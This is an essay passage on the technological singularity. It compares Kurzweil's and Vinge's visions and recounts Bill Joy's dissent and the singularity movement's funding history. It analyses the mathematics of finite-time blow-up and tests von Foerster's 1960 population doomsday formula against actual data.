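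Kurzweil also knew that hardware alone would not produce intelligence, and he expected the software to come from studying the brain. He predicted that scanners would become precise enough to give researchers an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight, because brain data might grow exponentially while understanding grew only steadily. Linden was right about the brain, which nobody has modelled in the way Kurzweil expected. This held machines back less than one might expect, because engineers instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of text.

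#### How Kurzweil differs from Vinge

Kurzweil describes the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He calls it neither utopian nor dystopian. He expects it to begin an epoch in which human intelligence merges with technology. People would add implants to their brains until the non-biological part did most of the thinking. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he predicts that tiny robots will connect the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s.

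| | Vinge (1993) | Kurzweil (2005 and 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | The arrival of greater-than-human intelligence | A period of very fast, deep change |
| Who drives it | Superhuman minds of any origin | People merged with their machines |
| When | Between 2005 and 2030 | 2045, after human-level AI in 2029 |
| How sudden | Possibly hours or days | Gradual, over decades |
| What comes next | Mostly unknowable, perhaps extinction | Forecasts to 2099 and beyond |

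Vinge, like Kurzweil, saw the merging of people with computers as a possible route to superhuman intelligence, but they disagree about what it would mean for the people involved. Kurzweil holds that the resulting intelligence will still represent human civilisation. Vinge thought that becoming their own successors was the best people could hope for, but it still troubled him. He argued that a mind that never grew would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that did grow would eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been.

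Kurzweil's version is much easier to invest in because people become the superhuman minds instead of being replaced by them. That gives people an obvious reason to hurry, since those alive when it happens would gain longer lives and greater abilities. Fisher and Severini also note that Kurzweil called the singularity humanity's "destiny". Critics often see this as religious, but it also suited a business audience, because investors who believe something is certain only have to work out who will own it.

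### Bill Joy's dissent

The best-known warning from inside the industry came from Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy met Kurzweil at a technology conference in 1998 and read an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In April 2000 he published his warning, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in *Wired*, whose staff had been friendly to the Extropians.

Joy accepted much of Kurzweil's forecast. He had once expected chips to stop improving at their usual rate around 2010, but progress in molecular electronics had persuaded him that this pace could continue for another thirty years. Machines would then be powerful enough to make Kurzweil's dreams possible, and Joy thought the result might be a disaster.

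Joy was as worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as about robots. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and the resources of a large state, but he thought a small group with the right knowledge might be able to make a dangerous organism. Organisms and tiny robots might also copy themselves, so one mistake could spread in a way that one explosion cannot. He asked scientists to refuse harmful work and to give up some lines of research altogether, which he called relinquishment.

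Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that researchers had cancelled their treatments because someone might misuse the technology. He preferred to invest in defences, with limited moratoriums on particular technologies. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, two writers on technology and society, accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he predicted how technology would develop but overlooked how societies would respond. The legal scholar John McGinnis (2010) argued that a ban on advanced AI would fail because the work is easy to hide and has many harmless uses.

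Kurzweil's objection works against a blanket ban on biotechnology, which Joy did not propose. McGinnis's objection, which resembles Vinge's argument against bans, is harder to answer. But it shows that relinquishment would be difficult, which does not reduce the danger. *Wired* reported in 2008 that the technologies Joy warned about had not reached the level he feared. Joy was writing about the twenty-first century, though, so eight years was too short to be much of a test.

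### Summits, courses and investors

The millionaire Yudkowsky had hoped for in 1999 turned out to be Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal. In February 2006 Thiel offered the Singularity Institute $100,000 to match other people's donations. That May, he, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University. The institute held the summit every year until 2012, in either the Bay Area or New York.

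The summits included critics as well as supporters. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted Kurzweil's timetable, spoke at the first one, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The science journalist John Horgan, who considered the singularity a religious vision, spoke in 2008, as did Vinge. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman appeared in 2012.

The 2010 summit was probably the most consequential. Its speakers included Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were founding DeepMind that year to build general-purpose AI. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose venture fund became one of the company's first investors, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Yudkowsky spent most of the years after the summit warning about what such companies might build, but in 2023 Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and with playing a critical part in the decision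 to start OpenAI.

He and Thiel later fell out. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that Thiel, in a September 2025 talk, described the Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". "Greta" refers to the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

Singularity University had a more conventional clientele. Kurzweil founded it with Peter Diamandis, the creator of the X Prize competitions, and announced it in a 2009 TED talk. It opened that year at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, with Google, Nokia and Autodesk among its corporate backers. Though never a university in the usual sense, it began as a nonprofit with a ten-week summer programme on using technology to solve global problems. It later became a company that sells executive courses, consultancy and help for start-ups. Executives take the courses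 to learn how fast-changing technology will affect their businesses, rather than whether people could survive the singularity, the question Vinge raised in 1993.

In December 2012 Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering, to work on machine learning and language. He had been writing about thinking machines for more than twenty years, and Google was one of the companies most able to build them.

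### Why the word went out of fashion

Also in December 2012, the Singularity Institute, which had tried to build a movement around the singularity, sold its name and the summit to Singularity University, a provider of courses. A month later, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Other people also had reasons to drop the word "singularity". It had become associated with Kurzweil and, through him, with living forever. Fisher and Severini argue that others distanced themselves from the movement's language because his view of history seemed mystical. The alternative terms were also more useful. A singularity is an event in history, so a company can hardly offer it as a product. AGI is something engineers can try to build, and researchers had been holding annual conferences on it since 2008. "Superintelligence" refers to a machine that people might need to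 control.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did the most to make the change respectable, with endorsements from Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Bostrom rejected the singularity arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and based his expectations about timing on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys reintroduced the old ideas. Only 31 per cent of the people approached answered, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, whose attendees probably already believed in AGI.

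That is a fair criticism of the sample, but the choice of sample may not have changed the answer much. The survey also went to the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and 29 responded. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050, compared with 2040 for all respondents. One would expect a larger gap if the forecast only echoed the Extropian list, although these 29 were also self-selected.

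Fisher and Severini have a stronger case with the company heads. Altman wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and described the coming future as unstoppable. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, distances himself from the singularity movement in *The Coming Wave* (2023), but still expects exponential growth to continue and to be almost impossible to control. Both men kept the forecast without calling it the singularity. Altman and others began using the word again in 2025 and 2026.

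## Could change ever become infinitely fast?

When the head of an AI company announces that the singularity has begun, some people take this to mean that change is about to become infinitely fast. Hardly anyone who studies the subject believes this, but the claim is precise enough to test. Some growth formulas reach infinity on a definite date, and mathematicians can work out which ones. The remaining question is whether anything real could follow such a formula all the way to that date.

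### How a formula reaches infinity

Suppose that A is the level of some technology, such as the speed of computers, and that better technology helps its makers improve it further. The usual way to write this is

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

where dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, k sets the general pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly progress feeds on itself. If r is 0, A grows in a straight line. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of growth, so A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate.

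To find out when A reaches infinity, ask how long each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes a time of dA/(kA<sup>r</sup>), because time is distance divided by speed. Adding up all these times, from the starting level A<sub>0</sub> to infinity, gives the blow-up time:

t* = A<sub>0</sub><sup>1−r</sup> / (k(r − 1))

A can become infinite in a finite time only if r is above 1. Later gains then come so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into that time. If r is 1 or less, the time needed for all the gains is infinite, so A never becomes infinite.

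In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so all four versions initially grow at 10 per cent a year.

| Exponent r | Level after 5 years | Level after 9 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | in year 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | in year 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | in year 10 |

The bottom row is the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) again. With r = 1.5, A reaches 4 in year 10, 16 in year 15, 100 in year 18 and 400 in year 19. The first fourfold gain, from 1 to 4, takes ten years, while the gain from 100 to 400 takes one. A passes 40,000 about five weeks before the end of year 20.

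Hans Moravec was surprised to find that an exponent only slightly above 1 leads to infinity, as an exponent of 2 does. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that as the exponent approaches 1, the date of the singularity moves further into the future but "never actually goes away". At the pace used in the table, an exponent of 1.001 gives a singularity in 10,000 years, which is exponential growth for any practical purpose.

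The formula also applies to systems that don't follow the equation exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if a system always improves at least as fast as the equation requires, with an exponent above 1, it must blow up by the date the formula gives at the latest. This condition has to hold at every level, however high. In practice, the exponent depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

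### Computers that design computers

In the speed explosion, programs design the computers they run on, and computing speed, A, follows the growth equation with an exponent of 2. Under human designers, computing speed already grew at a rate proportional to A. The programs also work at a speed proportional to A, which multiplies that rate by a second factor of A.

Yudkowsky's 1996 version has doublings after two years, one year, six months and so on, with the intervals adding up to four years. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, quotes it in full in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) and calls the reasoning behind it the most compelling argument for a singularity.

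The argument goes back to Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, which used different numbers. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and reasoned that it would halve every two once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. He then wrote two equations. In the first, spending on machines enlarges the scientific community, and the same spending adds more to it as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster as the community grows. Together, the equations make the community's growth depend on the square of its size, so its size reaches infinity at any positive level of spending.

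In Solomonoff's model, cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to reach infinity less than five times as long. If a year's budget, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51.

Solomonoff did not believe the infinity his equations produced. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid as they approach it. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because each stage so far had needed a radically new technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Beyond the technologies already in sight, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He conceded that infinity was "a bit high" and settled for a scientific community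 that grew a hundredfold in those 11 years.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models knowledge instead of money, and assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed follows an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed becomes infinite in the time people would have needed to make them about 2.7 times as fast. With a two-year doubling time, that takes 2.9 years. Yudkowsky's model takes four years because its designers wait for a whole doubling before they speed up, whereas in Moravec's model every small gain in speed immediately accelerates further gains.

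Yudkowsky, at least in 1996, wrote as if progress really would reach infinity. On the Extropian list, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the difficulty of getting smarter might grow so quickly that even smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky answered that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law", which he said would outpace any task, no matter how its difficulty grew. Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument.

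Hanson had the stronger argument. In his series, Yudkowsky assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, which Hanson doubted. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the one before, the designers' extra speed would only offset the extra thought, and every doubling would still take two years. Yudkowsky also assumes that nothing except thought takes time.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

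*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that a literal singularity needs growth faster than any exponential, so Moore's law alone would not be enough.

But growth faster than any exponential is not enough either. Ord, in his August 2026 analysis, replaces kA<sup>r</sup> with any rule for how the rate of improvement depends on the present level. The test is still whether the times taken by each small gain add up to a finite total. For the rule A log A the total is infinite, though only just. A then grows as a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially.

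Suppose A starts at 2 and improves at a yearly rate of 0.1 times A times its natural logarithm. It reaches about 7 in year 10, 170 in year 20, 1.1 million in year 30 and 27 quadrillion in year 40. A is finite in every year, but by year 60 it is larger than 10<sup>120</sup>, so a formula can avoid infinity and still predict a physically impossible value.

Ord suggests how such a rule might arise. If there are A AI researchers, and spillovers from the others' work make each one slightly more productive, in proportion to log A, then total progress follows A log A. He admits that the range of rules between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that a little duplicated effort could push the process out of it.

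Kurzweil had proposed the same rule in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec. According to Ord, he preferred it because it avoids a singularity, and he found it hard to explain how "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing" could come "from a finite world". Kurzweil had also derived hyperbolic formulas in an appendix to his 2005 book and dismissed them for much the same reason, according to the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011). So the best-known proponent of the technological singularity didn't believe in a mathematical one. His objection applies only to the point where a hyperbola reaches infinity, so growth could still be hyperbolic before then.

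### Improvement comes in steps

In the equations so far, every gain feeds back instantly. Real improvement happens in rounds, because somebody has to finish a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone and out again, so the volume rises in steps too short to notice. But a round of AI development may take months or years.

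Growth that would become infinite if it were continuous can stay finite if it happens in steps. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A<sup>2</sup>, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If A instead gains A<sup>2</sup> once per unit of time, it goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and every later value is also finite. This holds for any rule that gives finite gains in steps of fixed length, because only finitely many steps fit before any given date.

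A can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many steps fit into that time, so the steps have to get shorter. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time. He proves that A reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows past every limit as the steps accumulate. He names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover half the remaining distance, then half of what is left, and so on.

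A singularity requires the steps of change to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, all of them together take two years. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, a million of them take about 14 years, and the total keeps growing without limit, so there is no singularity.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time at step n shrinks as 1/n, and each step multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. A grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity in a finite time. In another, the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n<sup>1.01</sup>, and each step adds only 1/n to A. A still reaches infinity, after about 101 units of time.

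This also means that doubling time, the usual measure, can mislead. If each generation multiplies A by far more than the last, the doubling time can fall toward zero without a singularity, because the generation time stays at six months. Ord gives the example of an ability that grows 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Anyone using the standard growth equation would take this for a hyperbola, but if the pattern continued, the ability would not become infinite in a finite time.

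Jafari and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement. They propose that companies estimate the exponent from their own records of power, bandwidth and test scores, and treat a value above 1 as a warning. That is sensible, but such a value can't show whether a process will blow up. Ord points out that blow-up depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has reached, and that faster progress later can make up for slow progress over one stretch. He would count an exponent above 1 as limited evidence, and wants AI companies to report their generation times as well.

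### What a one-week floor does

If every doubling in Yudkowsky's series took at least a week to design, build and install, the steps could not shrink for ever, and the speed would never become infinite in a finite time.

| Doubling | Time it takes with no floor | Time it takes with a one-week floor | Speed afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1 year | 4 |
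| 7th | 11 days | 11 days | 128 |
| 8th | 6 days | 7 days | 256 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 7 days | 1 million |
| 40th | 0.1 milliseconds | 7 days | 1.1 trillion |

The floor makes no difference until the eighth doubling, which begins just under four years after the start. From then on, speed doubles every week, which is exponential growth. When the original series reaches infinity, computers in the version with the floor are a few hundred times faster than at the start. A year after the floor takes effect, speed has doubled another 52 times and is about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> times its starting value.

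Without the floor, the 40th generation of computers would go from design to working machine in the time light takes to travel about 34 kilometres. For the 60th generation, that distance would be about three centimetres, roughly the width of a large chip.

The floor makes growth exponential instead of infinite, but weekly doubling could not last long either. A machine that started at the speed of a human brain, which Kurzweil puts at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, and doubled its speed every week would pass his limit for the entire universe, 10<sup>90</sup>, in less than five years.

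A minimum of one week per round of improvement is a generous assumption. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades and that improving how companies train a model takes months. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that contributes only a small part of the whole system's improvement. He expects those quick gains to run out unless the model itself improves, so they would not make change infinitely fast on their own.

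He describes how an intelligence explosion might go. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As machines take over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than before. Finally, A nears some ceiling and growth slows, making the curve S-shaped. This is one plausible sequence, not a forecast, and it assumes that each round improves A by the same percentage. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear once the generation time reached its floor.

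### Infinities that come from the measuring scale

A measure of an AI's performance could reach infinity without breaking any law of physics. If an AI's makers record the average number of attempts between its mistakes on a routine task, the figure is 100 at 99 per cent accuracy, 1,000 at 99.9 per cent, and infinite at 100 per cent. Ord compares this with the horizon of a black hole, where Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 solution goes to infinity only because of the coordinates he chose. Physicists took decades to establish that nothing infinite happens there.

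Ord's example matters because a widely used measure of AI progress works in a similar way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. An infinite time horizon would mean that the model did tasks like those in METR's test with perfect reliability, but it could still be poor at learning new things or at original work.

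Hutter makes the same point with chess. Perfect play exists in theory, so it can be set at 1 on a scale of chess intelligence. If a program's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year, there is no explosion. But if the scale is changed to 1/(1 − score), the same program scores 10 when its original score is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and infinity at the end of the year. Hutter prefers the original scale because a player at 0.991 is only a tiny bit better than one at 0.99.

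Changing the scale can also hide growth. Computers' chess ratings on the Elo scale rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while their computing power grew exponentially. CITP presented this as evidence that exponential inputs produce only steady gains in ability. But the Elo scale is logarithmic: a player 100 points ahead should win about 64 per cent of the time, which is odds of roughly 16 to 9, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about the same factor. Ord observes that one could just as well say chess programs have been improving exponentially, measured by their odds against a fixed opponent.

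So whether progress counts as linear, exponential or faster can depend on the choice of scale. Whether it reaches infinity depends less on the scale, because if a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Switching from odds to Elo points, which are logarithmic, therefore can't create or remove a singularity. Only switching to or from a scale that fits an infinite range into a finite one, such as percentages, can do that.

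### What physics allows

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm and later worked on theories of the brain, has argued that there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. He concludes that a self-improving system would end up in the same place as any other, only a bit sooner, and that there would be no singularity. He is right that such limits rule out infinitely fast change. But his argument doesn't support "a bit sooner", because it doesn't show how far away the limits are or how much time self-improvement would save.

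One limit on computing speed is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, which is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> bits per second, no matter who designs it. A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid this limit, but its signals would still take time to travel.

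Jafari and colleagues build such limits into their equations, along with cooling, memory and the rate at which data can move. If these cap the rate of improvement, capability can't reach infinity on any date. A cap also rules out another case they consider, in which capability stays finite but its rate of change becomes infinite for an instant, like a curve that turns vertical at a definite height. Very rapid growth is still possible, however, and the caps themselves can be raised, for example by building more power stations.

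Hutter also expects physics to prevent a singularity in the strict sense, but he stresses how far computers could advance before reaching the limit. He distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. The inward kind ends when the matter has become the best computer that physics allows. The outward kind can spread no faster than light and ends when there is no more matter to convert. He thinks turning just the Earth into such a computer would come close enough to a true singularity for most purposes.

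Kurzweil's idea of colonising other universes might lift the limit, but that alone would not make a singularity. In a singularity, growth has to exceed every finite level before a fixed date, and nothing in his suggestion implies such a date. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that exceeding any finite level is exactly what mathematical singularities do, but an ordinary exponential also does this if it has long enough.

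Intelligence may also have a limit. Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed scoring an agent from 0 to 1 by how well it achieves its goals across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The theoretical agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It needs unlimited computation, so no real computer could run it. Hutter's simplest illustration of the limit is a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, where a player that never loses can't get any cleverer, however fast its computer becomes.

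Machines might still be much cleverer than people. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of his scale, though he can't rule it out. He also notes that a tiny advantage might decide the outcome between close competitors, as a split second can decide a race.

### Fast enough to look infinite

A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would experience a year in about 32 seconds. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers imagines researchers who switch on such a machine and go home for the weekend. When they return 72 hours later, it has had more than 8,200 years to think. Kuipers doesn't worry much, because he suspects that it would have gone mad from boredom. But if it had found ways to educate itself, it would have developed in ways that people could not imagine.

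From the laboratory, 8,200 years of thought would seem to happen at once, though no quantity would be infinite. The thinking might not seem fast to the machine. Hutter considers a simulated world that speeds up together with its inhabitants. The inhabitants would notice nothing except that the world outside appeared to slow down. If the speed-up were hyperbolic, their endless future would fit into a finite stretch of outside time, and they would see the outside universe come to a halt. For a while, outsiders might record events in the simulation and play them back in slow motion. Eventually they would see what looked like noise, and Hutter doubts that they would still associate it with intelligence.

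Even a very fast mind would have to wait for physical processes. To a mind a million times faster than ours, an experiment that takes a day would seem to last about 2,700 years. A drug trial or the construction of a chip factory would seem to take longer than humans have existed. Such a mind could replace many experiments with calculations, but not all of them. Only fields that consist mostly of thought, such as mathematics and software, would change almost instantly.

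Even a finite speed-up could be hard to live with. Solomonoff listed what the previous hundred years had brought, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of it arriving in a single year. He was describing what a scientific community a hundred times larger might achieve, assuming that output grows in proportion to the number of scientists.

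Ord considers a much weaker case, in which machines only make AI research ten times faster. The curve would then keep its old shape and contain no singularity of any kind. But each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress, and safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

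## Does history show change speeding up towards a fixed date?

A hyperbola fitted to historical data reaches infinity in a particular year, so anyone who fits one can calculate that year. People have done this with population, lists of inventions and the output of the world economy. Population is the best test because the prediction was published in 1960 and its date has now passed.

### The population equation

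The Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot called their paper in *Science* "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster suspected that humans differ because they can talk. More people can form larger coalitions against hunger and other hazards, so growth might speed up as numbers rise.

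He and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The population estimates typically lay about 7 per cent from the curve, and the date was uncertain by five and a half years either way. The .87 corresponds to 13 November, but naming the day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

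In the middle of 1960, 66.37 years remained. That number to the power 0.99 is 63.6, and 179 billion divided by 63.6 is 2.8 billion. In the middle of 2020, 6.37 years remained, and the same calculation gives 28.6 billion. The table compares the formula's values with the World Bank's mid-year counts, taken from *Population, Total for World* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

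| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years, the formula's estimates were too low. Letters to *Science* had called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as the historian Alan MacEachern recounts in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time, but they did not. Stuart Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two later articles in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule"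 from 1987. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose anniversary essay is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), notes that the curve beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

Demographers rightly objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to have a baby. But the formula's doubling time only drops below nine months in May 2025, so this objection did not rule out the curve for another 65 years. Past growth suggests a tighter limit. Hardly any country has grown by much more than 4 per cent a year through births alone, and the formula requires 4 per cent growth for the whole world from 2002.

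### Why the curve failed

The formula requires the yearly growth rate to be 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which was about 1.5 per cent in 1961 and 1.8 per cent in 1971. FRED's *Population Growth for World* shows actual growth above 2 per cent in every year from 1963 to 1971, which is how the population came to exceed the formula's prediction. Growth then slowed while the required rate kept rising, and from 1975 actual growth was below it. The population was so far above the prediction that it didn't fall below it until about 1993, so people were still remarking on how well the forecast was doing after the trend had broken. In the year to mid-2024, the formula required growth of about 42 per cent, and the population grew by just under 1 per cent.

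Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), a Czech account, gives the reasons researchers cite most often: family planning, more education for women, better contraception, the expense of raising children in cities, and fewer childhood deaths, so that parents no longer needed many births to be sure some children would survive. None of these is a shortage of food or space. Von Foerster's group had thought that technology would keep feeding people, and joked that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. They wanted society to halve the birth rate. The rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, although no government ran the "peoplo-stat", or population thermostat, that they imagined.

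IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) marked the predicted day, a Friday when the world had a little over eight billion people. The formula is wrong even allowing for its margin of error, because a date in 2032 would still require a population many times larger than the real one.

Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster's group mistook a passing phase for a permanent law. The group had defended their curve as permanent by calculating that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Birchenall counters that someone in 200 BCE who extended the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The curve also fails when extended far enough back, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before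 the universe existed.

### The refit with data to 2023

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) fitted the population record again, from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1 divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero on the date of the singularity, so any departure from it is easy to see.

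Yakovenko found three phases of population growth rather than a single hyperbola. Until about 3000 BCE the population grew roughly exponentially, taking about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. It then sped up along a gentle curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700 growth jumped to a much steeper curve, with a singularity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The economist Wim Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of accelerating growth to about 1700, using a model in which humanity first had to clear six unlikely hurdles. If Yakovenko is right about the earlier curve, someone who fitted the data up to 1700 would have predicted a date eleven centuries later than von Foerster's.

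Yakovenko says that the population stopped following the hyperbola after 2000, but in his own equation it departs earlier. His uncorrected curve gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.2 billion. To match the data he adds a term that bends the curve into a peak, and this term already lowers the curve considerably by the end of the twentieth century. His singularity date of 2030 partly depends on the term, because with this kind of peak he could not make dates of 2040 or 2050 fit the recent population counts.

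His corrected curve closely fits three centuries of data, peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The World Bank's count was 8.22 billion in mid-2025 and was rising by about 75 million a year, so it was on course to pass his maximum within months, about five years before the curve's peak. The United Nations expects around 10 billion people by 2100.

Other fits give different dates. *Hominid evolution* (2010) uses the data from before 2000 and puts the infinity at about 2040. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that later researchers found exponents from 0.7 to 1, a wide range for a proposed law.

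### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) covers far more than population. He starts from evolution, in which each stage uses the methods that the last one produced. In his account, cells came before DNA, which allowed evolution to record its results. Humans then began to make tools, and used them to make better ones. A technology that becomes cheaper also attracts more investment, so it improves faster still. A particular method, such as shrinking transistors, runs into limits, but by then another is ready to replace it. The result is a chain of S-curves whose overall path is exponential or steeper.

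His best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. Speed per dollar kept rising through five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. This looked like exponential growth at an increasing rate.

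Kurzweil's claim that new computing technologies take over from old ones has held up better than his claim that progress speeds up. Graphics chips, which do many calculations at once, did take over much of the work from ordinary processors. But when Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 models of graphics chip released between 2006 and 2021, they found that calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. The doubling time had therefore lengthened since 2001, whereas Kurzweil's theory required it to keep shrinking.

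Kurzweil also made a claim about technology as a whole, which is much harder to measure. He said that the "paradigm shift rate", the pace of fundamental changes in method, doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That total assumes that each decade runs throughout at the speed it should reach only at its end. A smooth increase gives about 15,000 years. The bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for progress.

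In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil made the same claim by saying that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, then as much again in only seven. The historian Michael Bess continues the series in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* and says that it "quickly veers into the absurd". If each interval were half the last, infinitely many would fit in before 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and they shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. Kurzweil's theory therefore gives no date at which progress becomes infinitely fast, though his rounded figures make it look as if it does.

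### The chart of milestones

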